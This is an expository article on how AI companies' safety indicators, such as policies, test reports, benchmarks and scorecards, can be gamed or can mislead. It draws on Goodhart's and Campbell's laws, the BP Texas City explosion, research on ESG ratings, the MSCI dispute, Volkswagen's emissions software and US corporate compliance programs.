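# Gaming of AI Safety Indicators Once Outsiders Rely on Them

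## Why a measure of safety can stop measuring it

An AI safety indicator is anything that people outside an AI company can observe and use as a sign of how safely the company works. Common indicators are published safety policies, a company's reports on its tests of a model before release, scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), the number of safety staff, outside audits, and scorecards in which an independent body grades several companies. Each stands in for what the company's staff do when they test a model, guard it against theft or decide whether to release it. Gaming an indicator means raising it without improving the practice it stands for, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Economists and social scientists have studied gaming since the 1970s, mostly in monetary policy, policing and education, and AI companies are a recent case.

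Outsiders rely on indicators because they cannot watch the practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the companies that build the most capable models keep much of the detail of how they build, test and safeguard them from the people who bear the consequences. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of a safeguard could help an attacker get round it, and much of the other withheld detail would mean little to a lay reader. What the companies publish seldom shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. When a company lets an outside tester in, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the tester publishes. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have a stake in the independent audits, with access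 to confidential material, that they propose as a remedy, but their description of the problem does not depend on that remedy.

Outsiders act on these indicators anyway. Journalists compare companies and write about the ones that lag. Investors and insurers try to judge their risk, and investors have long used ESG ratings, which score firms on environmental, social and governance performance. Engineers who worry about the technology may choose an employer partly for its reputation for care. Legislators can turn a voluntary policy into law or decide that it makes a law unnecessary. Courts and prosecutors weigh a company's internal rules after something goes wrong, as they already do with corporate compliance programs. Each of these decisions gives a company a reason to care about the indicator itself, in addition to any reason it had to care about safety.

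### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the multitask problem

The best-known account of what happens next began around 1970, when the Bank of England asked one of its economists, Charles Goodhart, whether it could predict how much money people in Britain would want to hold. He and a colleague found that broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, had a fairly stable relationship with national income and interest rates. The Bank used this result as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone should then be enough to control the money supply. It lifted the limits in 1971. Within a couple of years, as Goodhart recounts in *Whither Now?* (1997), the relationship had broken down, and broad money was growing far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain.

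Critics blamed the breakdown on lax policy. He agrees that policy was too weak but attributes much of the breakdown to the change in rules. Banks now competed so hard for deposits that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back. These loans raised the measure without financing anything. He also noticed that, across countries, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

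Goodhart put this in a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. In the original wording, as *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives it, a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone leans on it in order to control something. His own recollection in 1997 is blunter and omits "tend to". In an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a throwaway line based on limited observation. He also makes a point that the popular version leaves out, that the authority setting a target wants to show success too and may hold back when it sees someone manipulating the result.

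The popular version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the assessment of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was reworking a line by Keith Hoskin, in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996). Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more it is expected of students, the less it distinguishes between them. This mechanism differs from the one Goodhart had seen in the banks. Nobody needs to cheat, and the students may well have learned more than their predecessors. A safety policy could lose its value as a sign in the same way once every AI company has published one.

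The American social scientist Donald Campbell made a harsher claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He held that when decision-makers rely more on a quantitative indicator, people come under more pressure to corrupt it, and the indicator is also more likely to damage the activity that it was meant to track. His police example shows both effects. Some American authorities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of crimes that officers solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the statistic unreliable. They could also raise it through plea bargaining, which damaged justice as well as the statistic, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to earlier burglaries, probably including some he had not committed.

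Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he thought the census and the cost-of-living index were relatively immune. In Chicago, he observed, elaborate precautions protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census, yet people trusted the census more, and he thought they were right to. He explained that votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently. On this view, an indicator may be reliable largely because nobody has acted on it yet.

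Neither law needs dishonest people. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed how an honest worker can produce a similar result. Suppose a worker has two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. Let m be the effort on the measured task and u the effort on the unmeasured one, and let the cost of effort to the worker, C(m + u), depend only on the total. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of b for each unit of m, so the worker picks m and u to maximize b·m − C(m + u). Moving a unit of effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one raises the worker's pay by b and leaves C unchanged. Any bonus, however small, therefore draws all the effort out of the unmeasured task. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and, if willing to do some work for the fixed wage alone, may as well divide the effort as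 the employer asks. When the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage alone can therefore work better than adding a bonus, even if the employer can measure the other task well.

The all-or-nothing outcome assumes that the two tasks compete for the same effort. If work on one makes the other easier, a bonus on the measured task can raise both. Whether the tasks compete is therefore the main question when outsiders reward an AI company for some safety work and cannot see the rest. Suppose a scorecard counts published test reports, but its graders cannot judge how well the company protects its model files from theft. If engineers move from security to report-writing, they may write accurate, useful reports, and the company may still end up less safe. But if the reports force the company to build testing tools that its security staff also need, the scorecard improves both reporting and security.

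### Four ways a score can rise

A scorecard might grade companies on how they check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If a company's grade rises from D to B in a year, any of the following could explain the change.

1. Practice improved. The company hired biologists to run the tests, and its managers now hold back each release until the results are in.
2. The company disclosed practice that it already had. It had run the same tests for two years and kept the results private, and this year it published them.
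3. The company made a cosmetic change, one that raises the indicator and leaves practice as it was. It published a policy under which test results "inform" its release decisions, while the release team went on reading the results after the launch, if at all.
4. The measurement changed. The publisher of the scorecard dropped a question on which the company had scored nothing, or the company switched to an easier set of test questions.

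An outsider who sees only the grade cannot tell these apart, and an actual rise may combine several of them. Disclosure is hard to classify. It doesn't change practice, so a strict reader might call it gaming, but it should be counted separately because it brings the score closer to the practice, while a cosmetic change moves the score further away. Disclosure stops being harmless when a company publishes only its flattering results, because the score then rises above what the practice deserves.

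A measurement can change without the company's involvement, since a rater may revise its questions for good reasons. The change is gaming when the company itself switches to an easier measure, whatever its motive. An improvement on a graded item also does not show that the company is doing better overall, because the company may have taken the effort from work that nobody grades.

People who game a measure may not see what they are doing as gaming. Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana in which outside contractors taught disadvantaged pupils and were paid according to gains in the pupils' test scores. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. They replied that a better score on that test was the goal everyone had agreed on. A company that meets a scorecard's criteria to the letter could reasonably make the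 same defence, since the scorecard's publisher chose the criteria. Even if this defence lessens the blame, it does not make the test scores good evidence of what the pupils had learned.

### Measures that were wrong from the start

A measure can also mislead when nobody has gamed it. On 23 March 2005, explosions and a fire at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, found in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* that managers at BP Group and at the refinery had concentrated on personal safety and given "very little, if any, emphasis" to process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which are frequent and mostly hurt one person at a time. Process safety concerns the equipment and routines that keep flammable and toxic materials contained. Failures of process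 safety are rare, but a single one can kill many people.

BP judged its safety record by its injury rate. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the U.S. Chemical Safety Board during its investigation of the Texas City explosion, said this gave a misleading indication of process safety, according to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007). The Board said that most attention went to the injury rate while the "overall safety culture and process safety management program had serious deficiencies". After an urgent recommendation from the Board, BP formed and paid for a separate panel that looked at all five of its US refineries. According to the Board, the panel reported "material deficiencies" in January 2007.

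The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, also relied on injury rates, aiming its inspections at sites where they were high. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the agency had made only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents from 1985 to 2005.

These findings hold even if nobody falsified the rate. Preventing falls is worth doing, and the rate may have recorded them correctly. The mistake was in what BP and the regulator took the rate to show. This may be an example of the variety of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant call causal. Two things can go together because a third, such as careful management, produces both, and working directly on one of them then leaves the other unchanged. A low injury rate might have been a fair sign of a well-run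 plant even if working directly to lower it did nothing to improve how the plant was run.

Gaming and mistaken measurement leave different traces and call for different remedies. Gaming requires pressure, so a gamed indicator should have tracked practice until people began acting on it, and diverged from it afterwards. A mistaken indicator never tracked the practice in question. Verification, which means checking a claim with evidence that the company does not control, can expose a cosmetic change, but it does not help with a mistaken measure. An auditor who recounted every injury at Texas City might well have confirmed the rate. Similarly, an AI company could achieve an excellent, honestly measured rate of refusing dangerous requests, and outsiders would learn nothing from it about whether a thief could copy the model and remove its safeguards.

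Such a measure can stay in use even after its flaws are exposed. In July 2012, five years after its report on Texas City, the Board presented preliminary findings on the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, the Board's investigators said that BP, the rig operator Transocean, trade associations and US regulators had largely judged offshore safety by personal injuries and deaths.

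### Documents, resources, processes and outcomes

After the Texas City refinery explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP's senior executives monitor both lagging indicators of process safety, which count past accidents and leaks, and leading indicators, which measure the state of safeguards before an accident. Outsiders see much less of AI companies, so it helps to sort those companies' indicators more finely, by what the outsider is looking at.

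Documents such as safety frameworks and system cards are the easiest safety indicators for outsiders to see. In a safety framework, a company sets out which model capabilities it counts as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. In a system card, it reports on a given model's tests, risks and safeguards. Writing these documents takes little effort compared with doing what they describe, but a written commitment does give critics something definite to hold the company to.

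Resources are the staff, money and computing power that a company devotes to safety. They are harder to produce than a document, but a company can relabel existing employees as safety staff, and a count of researchers doesn't show what they work on or whether anyone listens to them.

Processes are the steps that people in the company take, such as running a test before a release, admitting an auditor, or giving a named official the power to stop a launch. They are the closest to what the company does in practice but also the hardest to observe, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own account unless someone independent has been inside the company.

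Outcomes are results such as benchmark scores, the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards, and accidents. They are often the strongest evidence about frequent events. When the feared event is rare, there may be almost no outcomes to count until it happens, and people are tempted to count something more common instead, as with the injury rate at Texas City. Benchmark scores also reflect behaviour only under test conditions, which the company may know in advance.

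Most scorecards add up items of several kinds, so a company's total depends on the criterion weights, which set how much each item counts. If a page of policy earns as many points as a year of security work, writing the policy is the easiest way to raise the grade. Economists model this as a choice between real and cosmetic effort.

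## ESG ratings

ESG ratings are useful for studying how companies make that choice. Raters have scored thousands of companies for many years against written criteria, and researchers can compare the scores with outside records, such as press reports of labour abuses and the pollution figures that American factories must file with the government. Most raters are private firms, including MSCI, Sustainalytics, Refinitiv and S&P Global. Estimates of the number of raters range from at least 160 (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024, *ESG Ratings Management*) to more than 600 (Esade, *ESG ratings shape markets*).

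A rating can cost a company money even when nothing at the company has changed. Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022) found in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance* that when Sustainalytics revised its method, a fall of one standard deviation in a company's rating moved its share price by about 1% in a month. The effect was temporary, and they attributed it mostly to retail investors who followed the new numbers blindly. Ryf and co-authors (2023) found that lenders charged higher interest margins to companies whose ratings had dropped only because a rater changed its method. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2024) looked at downgrades in general in *The economic impact of ESG ratings* and measured share returns 2.37% below normal over a year. They think fund managers use the ratings mainly to comply with their funds' ESG mandates and learn little from them about the companies.

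### How a rater builds a score

Until October 2019, a Sustainalytics rating was a weighted sum. For each criterion the rater gave the company a raw score s between 0 and 100 and a weight w, and the rating was

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

with the weights adding up to 100%. Sustainalytics used 163 criteria in all and applied about 60 of them to a company at any one time. Some asked whether the company had a written policy, for instance on human rights. Others asked what it disclosed, or how it performed on something like staff turnover or carbon emissions. The scorecards that grade AI companies mostly use the same arithmetic.

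Cornaggia and Cornaggia use data for one anonymous company from September and October 2011 to show how a rating can move. Sustainalytics raised the weight on "other programmes to reduce key environmental impacts" from 1% to 1.5%, and in the same month the company's raw score on that criterion rose from 25 to 50. The criterion's contribution to the rating rose from 0.25 points to 0.75. Sustainalytics also raised the weight on controversies and incidents in the company's operations from 3% to 6.5%. The company already had the full 100 points on this criterion, so the criterion's contribution rose from 3 points to 6.5 without any action by the company. Some of the extra weight came from carbon intensity, on which the company scored zero.

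Such unearned gains may be common. Bloomberg Businessweek looked at 155 upgrades by MSCI and concluded that as many as half of the companies had done nothing and had benefited from changes in MSCI's method, so those upgrades did not involve gaming by the company. IR Impact's *Inside the world of ESG ratings* (2022) adds that the remaining upgrades often rewarded box-ticking, such as running an employee survey, and rarely a cut in carbon emissions.

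### The Sustainalytics study

Jess and Kimberly Cornaggia, finance professors at Pennsylvania State University, studied whether companies respond to the weights. If a company ignores its rating, its raw score on a criterion should not depend on how much the criterion counts. They followed 300 companies that Sustainalytics rated every month from August 2009 to September 2019, leaving out banks, insurers and utilities. They had nearly 1.8 million observations, each recording one company's score on one criterion in one month.

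Weights and raw scores could rise together for many reasons that have nothing to do with a company's response, so the Cornaggias estimated the following regression:

s(i,c,t) = β·w(i,c,t) + firm-by-criterion effect + firm-by-month effect + criterion-by-month effect + error.

Here s is company i's raw score on criterion c in month t, and w is the weight on it. The regression also includes the weights in the months just before and just after. Each fixed effect is a constant that the regression fits separately for every pair, and it absorbs whatever the observations in that pair have in common.

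The firm-by-criterion effect removes a company's usual standing on a criterion, so a long record of good environmental policy is not mistaken for a response. The firm-by-month effect removes any general rise in a company's scores in a given month, which matters because raw scores drifted upwards throughout the decade. The criterion-by-month effect removes changes that affected all companies on a criterion at once, such as those caused by growing pressure to appoint more diverse boards. The estimate of β then depends on cases where a company gained on a criterion that had come to count for more in its own rating, relative to its other criteria and to other companies on the same criterion that month.

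The estimated β was 0.90, meaning that a rise of one percentage point in a criterion's weight went with a rise of 0.9 points in the raw score in the same month. This is about 14% of the standard deviation of monthly changes, which is 6.56 points. The estimate is not very precise, with a standard error of 0.43. It was positive in ten of the eleven calendar years and statistically significant in five. The effect tended to be strongest for environmental criteria and was not significant for governance criteria.

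The average effect is also small. The average criterion has a weight of only 1.6%, so a change of one percentage point in weight is large. When Sustainalytics raised a weight, the average rise was from 1.54% to 1.98%, and the average raw score went from 46.2 to 47.2. Raw scores took only 17 different values, most often 0 or 100, and rarely changed from one month to the next. The average gain of one point therefore probably means that a few scores jumped and most did not move. If every jump were 25 points, about one case in 25 would be enough to produce that gain. On this reading, most companies did nothing in the month when the weight rose.

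Among those that did move, raw scores rose when weights rose but did not fall when weights fell. This is what one would expect if companies were adding documents, since a company has no reason to withdraw a policy once it counts for less. The Cornaggias also sorted the criteria into preparedness, disclosure and performance. The link between weight and score was strongest for preparedness, which covers mostly written policies, such as one against money laundering. A company can draft a simple policy at short notice, while staff turnover or board diversity would take much longer to change.

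### Did anything change besides the score?

Scores that rise within a month could still reflect real improvement, if companies are quick. To test this, the Cornaggias split each raw score into the part that the weight predicts and a residual, and checked whether the predicted part was associated with better conduct. Their first measure of conduct came from RepRisk, a company that collects news reports of environmental, social and governance incidents. Higher predicted scores were not associated with fewer incidents over the next twelve months, even when incidents were weighted by severity, novelty or reach.

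Their second measure was the US Environmental Protection Agency's Toxics Release Inventory, which records how many pounds of toxic chemicals companies release, recycle, treat or transfer. They looked at the same year and the following two years. They found nothing when they used all environmental criteria. When they used only the performance criteria, two of the seven measures showed a statistically significant reduction after two years, but the larger reduction was about 0.5% of a standard deviation.

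These null results are weaker evidence of cosmetic change than they first appear. If only a small share of scores jump when a weight rises, even genuine improvements at those companies would lower the average number of incidents very little, and the test could easily miss them. A new data-privacy policy would also not reduce incidents involving toxic chemicals. More seriously, the residual part of the raw score did not predict fewer incidents for any of the three pillars, and it predicted slightly more incidents that cut across pillars. So on these tests the raw scores hardly tracked conduct even apart from any effect of the weights, which makes them more like the injury rate at Texas City than like a good measure that companies spoiled by aiming at it.

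The Cornaggias also tested explanations in which the rater, not the company, is responsible. Sustainalytics might rewrite its scoring rules for a criterion whenever it changes the weight. Raw scores did become more volatile when weights rose, as this would predict, but new rules could push scores either way, and on average the scores went up. This is a good but incomplete answer, because an analyst who re-examines a criterion that now counts for more may find documents that earlier analysts missed, and such corrections would mostly raise scores.

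Sustainalytics does not appear to be choosing criteria to please the companies. If it were giving weight to criteria on which they do well and dropping those on which they do badly, scores should fall before it drops a criterion, and new criteria should start with higher average scores than the dropped ones had. Instead, scores rose slightly before Sustainalytics dropped a criterion, and criteria had a higher average score in the month it dropped them (61.5) than new ones had on introduction (47.6).

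The Cornaggias' preferred explanation is that companies influence the rating at the last step, when Sustainalytics sends each company a draft and asks for comments and further information before publishing. Its head of ESG research has written that new information does not always change a rating, but that some companies "forcefully argue for their point of view". Two other findings fit this explanation. The response to weights was generally larger at companies with more ESG funds among their shareholders, though the Cornaggias call this pattern "not stark". It was also generally larger at companies that earn more of their revenue in Europe, where customers have cared about ESG issues for longer, though the Cornaggias concede that Europe's regulation might explain this.

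The researchers did not see the comments that companies sent, so some of the rise in scores may reflect disclosure of existing policies rather than cosmetic changes. A company that learns that a criterion now counts for more may send in a policy that it has had for years but never published. That would raise its score within the month, with less effort than writing a new policy, and leave news reports and toxic releases unchanged. The study makes a good case that scores rose without any detectable change in practice, but it cannot settle how much of the rise was cosmetic, and it offers no evidence that anybody meant to deceive.

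The design is still the most careful in this literature, and it suggests general tests for telling improvement from gaming. The study won a best-paper prize at a sustainable finance conference in 2024, but it had not appeared in a journal as of February 2026, when *Jess Cornaggia CV* (2026) listed it as a working paper dated 2026.

### Companies that improved, and companies that gave less

Other researchers have found that ratings can change conduct. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel (2010) studied companies that an ESG rater, KLD Research & Analytics, had just begun to rate. As Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024) summarise it in *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?*, companies with poor first ratings went on to improve their performance more than companies with good ones. Chatterji and Toffel measured performance by toxic emissions, the kind of record in which the Cornaggias found almost no change.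 The two results are compatible because Chatterji and Toffel looked at companies publicly marked as poor performers, whereas the Cornaggias looked at small shifts in the weights inside a rating. Managers may well respond to an embarrassing grade but never notice that a criterion now counts for 2% instead of 1.5%.

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found that companies adjusted their ESG practices after a rating upgrade or downgrade, but only in governance. They found no significant effect on capital spending, which would normally include new equipment to cut pollution.

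In the early 1990s, KLD rated large American companies on charitable giving and labelled a company generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pre-tax profits. Its founders hoped this would encourage the other companies to give more. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos of Brigham Young University, reports that companies without the label did not respond, while those with it cut their giving by about a quarter, from an average of just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%.

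Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers feared looking too generous at a time when most investors expected them to maximise profits. Analysts and institutional investors did mark down favourably rated companies, though more slowly than the companies cut their giving. Lewis and Carlos can largely rule out that generous companies were drifting back to a normal level, since the gap between the two groups had lasted many years before the rating began. They can less easily rule out that some companies learned they could give less and still keep the label, since the new average is almost exactly at KLD's cut-off. The average doesn't show how many companies gave just enough to stay above the cut-off and how many chose to fall below it.

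On either explanation, KLD's rating described the companies accurately when it was published, but publishing it made their conduct worse. Campbell warned about this kind of distortion.

### Refinitiv stops rewarding silence

In April 2020 Refinitiv changed how it scores missing information. Many of its criteria are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a water-efficiency policy. Refinitiv used to give a company half of the points if it published nothing on the matter. It began giving none, because it wanted companies to disclose more. Scores fell for 86% of the companies that Kiesel and Schnitzler studied. The average change was a loss of 7.8 points out of 100, and some companies lost as many as 25.

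Kiesel and Schnitzler followed 6,149 companies from 2018 to 2023 and found that those whose ESG scores fell most later recovered most. A loss larger by one standard deviation, or about 7.5 points, was associated with about two points more of later recovery, when a company's score typically changed by 2.3 points. Among companies that lost more than ten points, the share that had published a sustainability report rose from 40% before the change to more than 80% two years later, and the share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60%. The companies did not become more likely to sign the UN Global Compact, a set of principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Their ratings from S&P Global also rose, and they became more likely to answer its questionnaires.

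Kiesel and Schnitzler do not claim that the companies were responding to the rating, although the recovery looks like such a response. The companies that lost most were already catching up in the 2019 figures, which cover a period before the change of method, and they did not catch up faster in 2020. Kiesel and Schnitzler think it most plausible that these companies had begun to report more anyway. Refinitiv's change may have sped this up, but the data are not enough to separate the two effects. Someone who compared only 2019 with 2022 would have attributed the whole recovery to the new method.

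Kiesel and Schnitzler also found that high emitters tended to gain from the new method because they already reported a good deal. These companies later cut their carbon intensity, meaning their emissions relative to their size, although the change in their total emissions was not statistically significant. The companies that improved their paperwork most were a different group. Kiesel and Schnitzler suggest that this group was only starting on sustainability and that an effect on its emissions may come later.

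Interviews also suggest that companies responded with paperwork. Kiesel and Schnitzler cite one study of 18 Italian companies, which mainly improved their disclosure and did less about performance, and another of 60 international companies, which often made symbolic changes to raise their ratings. But Refinitiv had asked for more disclosure, so a company that published its first honest sustainability report earned its points fairly. A committee may or may not have any influence, and one would have to follow its decisions to find out.

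### Why raters disagree

ESG ratings of the same company often differ widely, unlike credit ratings, which agree closely. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six raters' scores in a 2022 paper and found an average correlation of about 0.54. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores always rise and fall together, and 0 that they have no relation.) The scores from Refinitiv and S&P Global, the two raters in Kiesel and Schnitzler's study, have a correlation of 0.62.

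ESG ratings diverge for three reasons. Raters may differ in scope, as when one counts a company's lobbying and another leaves it out. They may differ in measurement, as when both judge how a company treats its workers but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases. They may also give the same item different weights. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite a finding that measurement accounts for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. Raters thus disagree mostly about the facts and much less about which facts matter more.

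This disagreement weakens a company's reward for real improvement, because another rater may not notice the improvement. Ehsan Azarmsa and Joel Shapiro have argued that companies may therefore do too little to improve. The disagreement also gives outsiders reason not to trust any single rating, though the average may be informative. George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon found that the consensus of several raters predicted later ESG news about a company, while individual ratings did not necessarily do so, particularly when the raters disagreed a lot.

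### One standard or several

In a model by the economists Pierre Chaigneau and Nicolas Sahuguet, several ESG raters are harder to game than one standard when a manager has an incentive to do well on measures of social performance and can predict how each decision will affect them. This is a reason against having raters agree on one standard, which many users of ESG ratings would like.

As a simplified example, suppose a manager can afford one of two projects. The first does 10 units of good and the second does 6. Rater A misjudges both and would score them 8 and 11, while Rater B would score them 11 and 7. If only A's score counts, the manager picks the second project, which does less good. If the average counts, the first project scores 9.5 and the second 9, so the manager picks the first. Knowing one rater's errors helps the manager less when the result also depends on a rater who makes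 different errors.

More generally, suppose that each of n raters makes an error of standard deviation σ and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average then has a variance of

σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With six raters and unrelated errors, the average error is about 40% as large as a single rater's. If ρ is 0.8, it is still 91% as large, and six raters are hardly better than one. Harmonising the ratings pushes ρ towards 1. (The correlation of 0.54 between actual ratings does not reveal ρ, since two raters may agree because both are right.)

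The argument depends on the raters making different mistakes. If they all give points for a written policy, a company can write one policy and gain with everyone. The Refinitiv episode suggests that this happens, since the companies that published more reports after 2020 improved with S&P Global too. Companies can also choose which raters to engage with. *Rate the Raters 2025* (ERM Sustainability Institute, 2025), a survey of several hundred companies by the consultancy ERM, found that the number of raters a company typically engages with has dropped significantly. A company that works on its score with only the two raters its investors use faces much less diversity than the size of the market implies. The Cornaggias found a response to Sustainalytics' weights even though Sustainalytics was one rater among many.

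The case for harmonising is also stronger than the model implies if the harmonised part is the data, because the model's objection applies fully only to a single scoring rule. BSI Economics' *Discrepancies between companies’ ESG ratings* reports that Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon proposed common rules for what companies disclose and a common taxonomy of ESG categories, to which raters and companies would map their data. More than half of the disagreement between raters comes from measurement, so shared data could remove a lot of noise while leaving each rater free to choose its own criteria and weights. Managers would still have to satisfy several scoring rules, but they would have less room to give each rater a different account of their company.

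Azarmsa and Shapiro's *The Market for ESG Ratings* models a market in which raters choose how many subjects to cover. Investors would learn most if each rater specialised in a different subject, such as climate or labour. But when investors care a lot about several subjects, raters end up covering all of them, with less effort on each. Competition alone may therefore produce many raters with similar, shallow criteria, and having several raters protects least against gaming in that case.

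### What European law requires of raters

The European Union regulates how ESG raters operate but not the methods they use. Its regulation on ESG ratings, adopted in 2024, has applied since 2 July 2026, with transitional rules for raters already in business. Raters based in the EU need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, which then supervises them, and small raters face lighter rules for a time. Raters from outside the EU need one of several forms of recognition to offer ratings there.

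Raters must publish their methods, including the main assumptions and data sources, and must state whether a rating measures the risk to a company's finances, the company's effect on the world, or both. They should rate environmental, social and governance matters separately. A rater that combines them into a single grade must disclose the weight of each. A rater must also keep consulting work in a separate legal entity. One large rater, Institutional Shareholder Services, belongs to a group that sells companies advice on improving their ESG ratings.

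The regulation requires a rater to notify a company before issuing its first rating, so that the company can point out factual errors. According to the Cornaggias, companies influenced Sustainalytics through a similar step, but the regulation limits the company's part to errors of fact. Published weights let investors see when a rating has risen only because the rater changed its calculation, but they also show companies which criterion would raise their rating most. The regulation does not require anyone to check what a company reports about itself.

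### The dispute over MSCI's committees

ESG raters have interests of their own. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) found that companies got higher ratings when they shared a major owner with the rater, and that companies whose ratings started out high for this reason later did worse on ESG. A 2026 dispute concerned raters' subtler interest in keeping ratings stable.

MSCI calculates a numerical score for each company and converts it into a letter grade, from CCC to AAA. A committee reviews some results, for instance those that would move a company to the top or bottom grade, or by two or more grades at once. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) describes how Florian Berg, Jess Cornaggia and two co-authors used MSCI's published rules to reconstruct the scores of about 16,000 companies a year from 2014 to 2022,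 then compared them with the scores MSCI issued. The issued scores clustered just short of the thresholds for both upgrades and downgrades, while the underlying scores before review did not. The researchers infer that committees often kept scores from crossing these thresholds so that MSCI's investor clients would not have to keep buying and selling shares to match new grades.

They also found that the committees' adjustments were larger when MSCI's grade would otherwise have differed from a competitor's. To check that the two raters were not just reacting to the same news, they used the competitor's 2020 rewrite of its past ratings. MSCI's adjustments had followed the original ratings, not the rewritten ones. Companies' shares fell by 2.8% on average in the year after a downgrade, but did not fall when MSCI held a downgrade back.

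MSCI (2026) rejects these claims. It says the researchers could not reproduce its scoring parameters, which can change within a year, and ignored a 2020 change in its method. It also says that its analysts have no access to competitors' ESG scores and that its ratings have among the lowest correlations with those of other raters. It published the current distribution of scores for about 9,000 companies, which shows no bunching near the rating cutoffs, and says it discloses committee adjustments and gives clients the unadjusted scores.

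These replies vary in strength. Errors in the reconstruction could lead the researchers to blame a committee for a difference that came from somewhere else, but they would not so easily explain why the scores MSCI itself issued bunched near the boundaries between ratings. The smooth distribution dates from April 2026, but the study ends in 2022, and MSCI says it corrected any such patterns in the past by updating its method. A low overall correlation with other raters is compatible with a nudge towards them in borderline cases, though it is hard to see how analysts could follow scores they cannot look at.

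Both sides also cite nearly the same figure. The researchers find it striking that only 24.3% of reassessments led to a new grade, while MSCI says that at least 25% of its grades change every year and that this pace rules out systematic suppression. Neither figure settles the dispute without a count of the grades that the calculation alone would have changed. MSCI says its clients can get the scores from before the adjustments, so someone with access could compare them with the issued scores without reconstructing them. For now, the bunching between 2014 and 2022 is fairly well supported, but the motive is inferred, and MSCI denies it.

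If the researchers are right, the companies whose grades stayed the same had not gamed anything, and some had missed an upgrade they deserved. Outsiders would still be wrong to infer from a steady grade that a company's conduct had not changed.

### Volkswagen

In September 2015 the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices, which pick companies by their scores in an annual sustainability assessment, named Volkswagen the leader among carmakers. Days later, on 18 September, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. The software recognised a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The publishers removed Volkswagen from the indices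 in October.

The assessment had relied largely on companies' own reports, so it had little chance of finding Volkswagen's software. The official emissions test measured an outcome directly, but Volkswagen beat it as well, because the test always followed the same routine and the car could recognise it.

The exposure began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test diesel cars on ordinary American roads, using portable instruments that sampled the exhaust. The two Volkswagens they tested emitted 5 to 35 times the limit, while the one BMW generally met it. The engineers published the results in May 2014 without knowing the cause. Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions had caused the excess emissions, and recalled cars for repair. The California Air Resources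 Board then tested repaired cars on the road and in the laboratory and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted using the software in early September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

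## Corporate compliance programs

A compliance program is the set of internal rules, training, reporting lines and checks with which a company tries to prevent and detect lawbreaking. When American prosecutors and judges deal with a company that has broken the law, they consider what it had done to prevent the offence, and much of their evidence comes from this program. A program they judge to be good can lower a fine or spare the company a criminal charge, so a company has reason to want one whether or not it works.

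US federal courts have given companies credit for effective compliance programs since 1 November 1991, when sentencing guidelines for organisations took effect. The United States Sentencing Commission, which wrote the guidelines, hoped they would give companies a strong financial reason to police themselves, according to three of its staff in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022). A judge starts with a base fine, normally the largest of the company's gain, the victims' loss and an amount from a table. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at five points. The score goes up if, for example, senior staff took part in the crime, and down if the company reported it or had an effective compliance program. With five points, the fine is between one and two times the base fine. An effective program takes off three points, which lowers the range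 to 0.4 to 0.8 times the base fine. On a base fine of $10 million, the program would cut the range by 60%, from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

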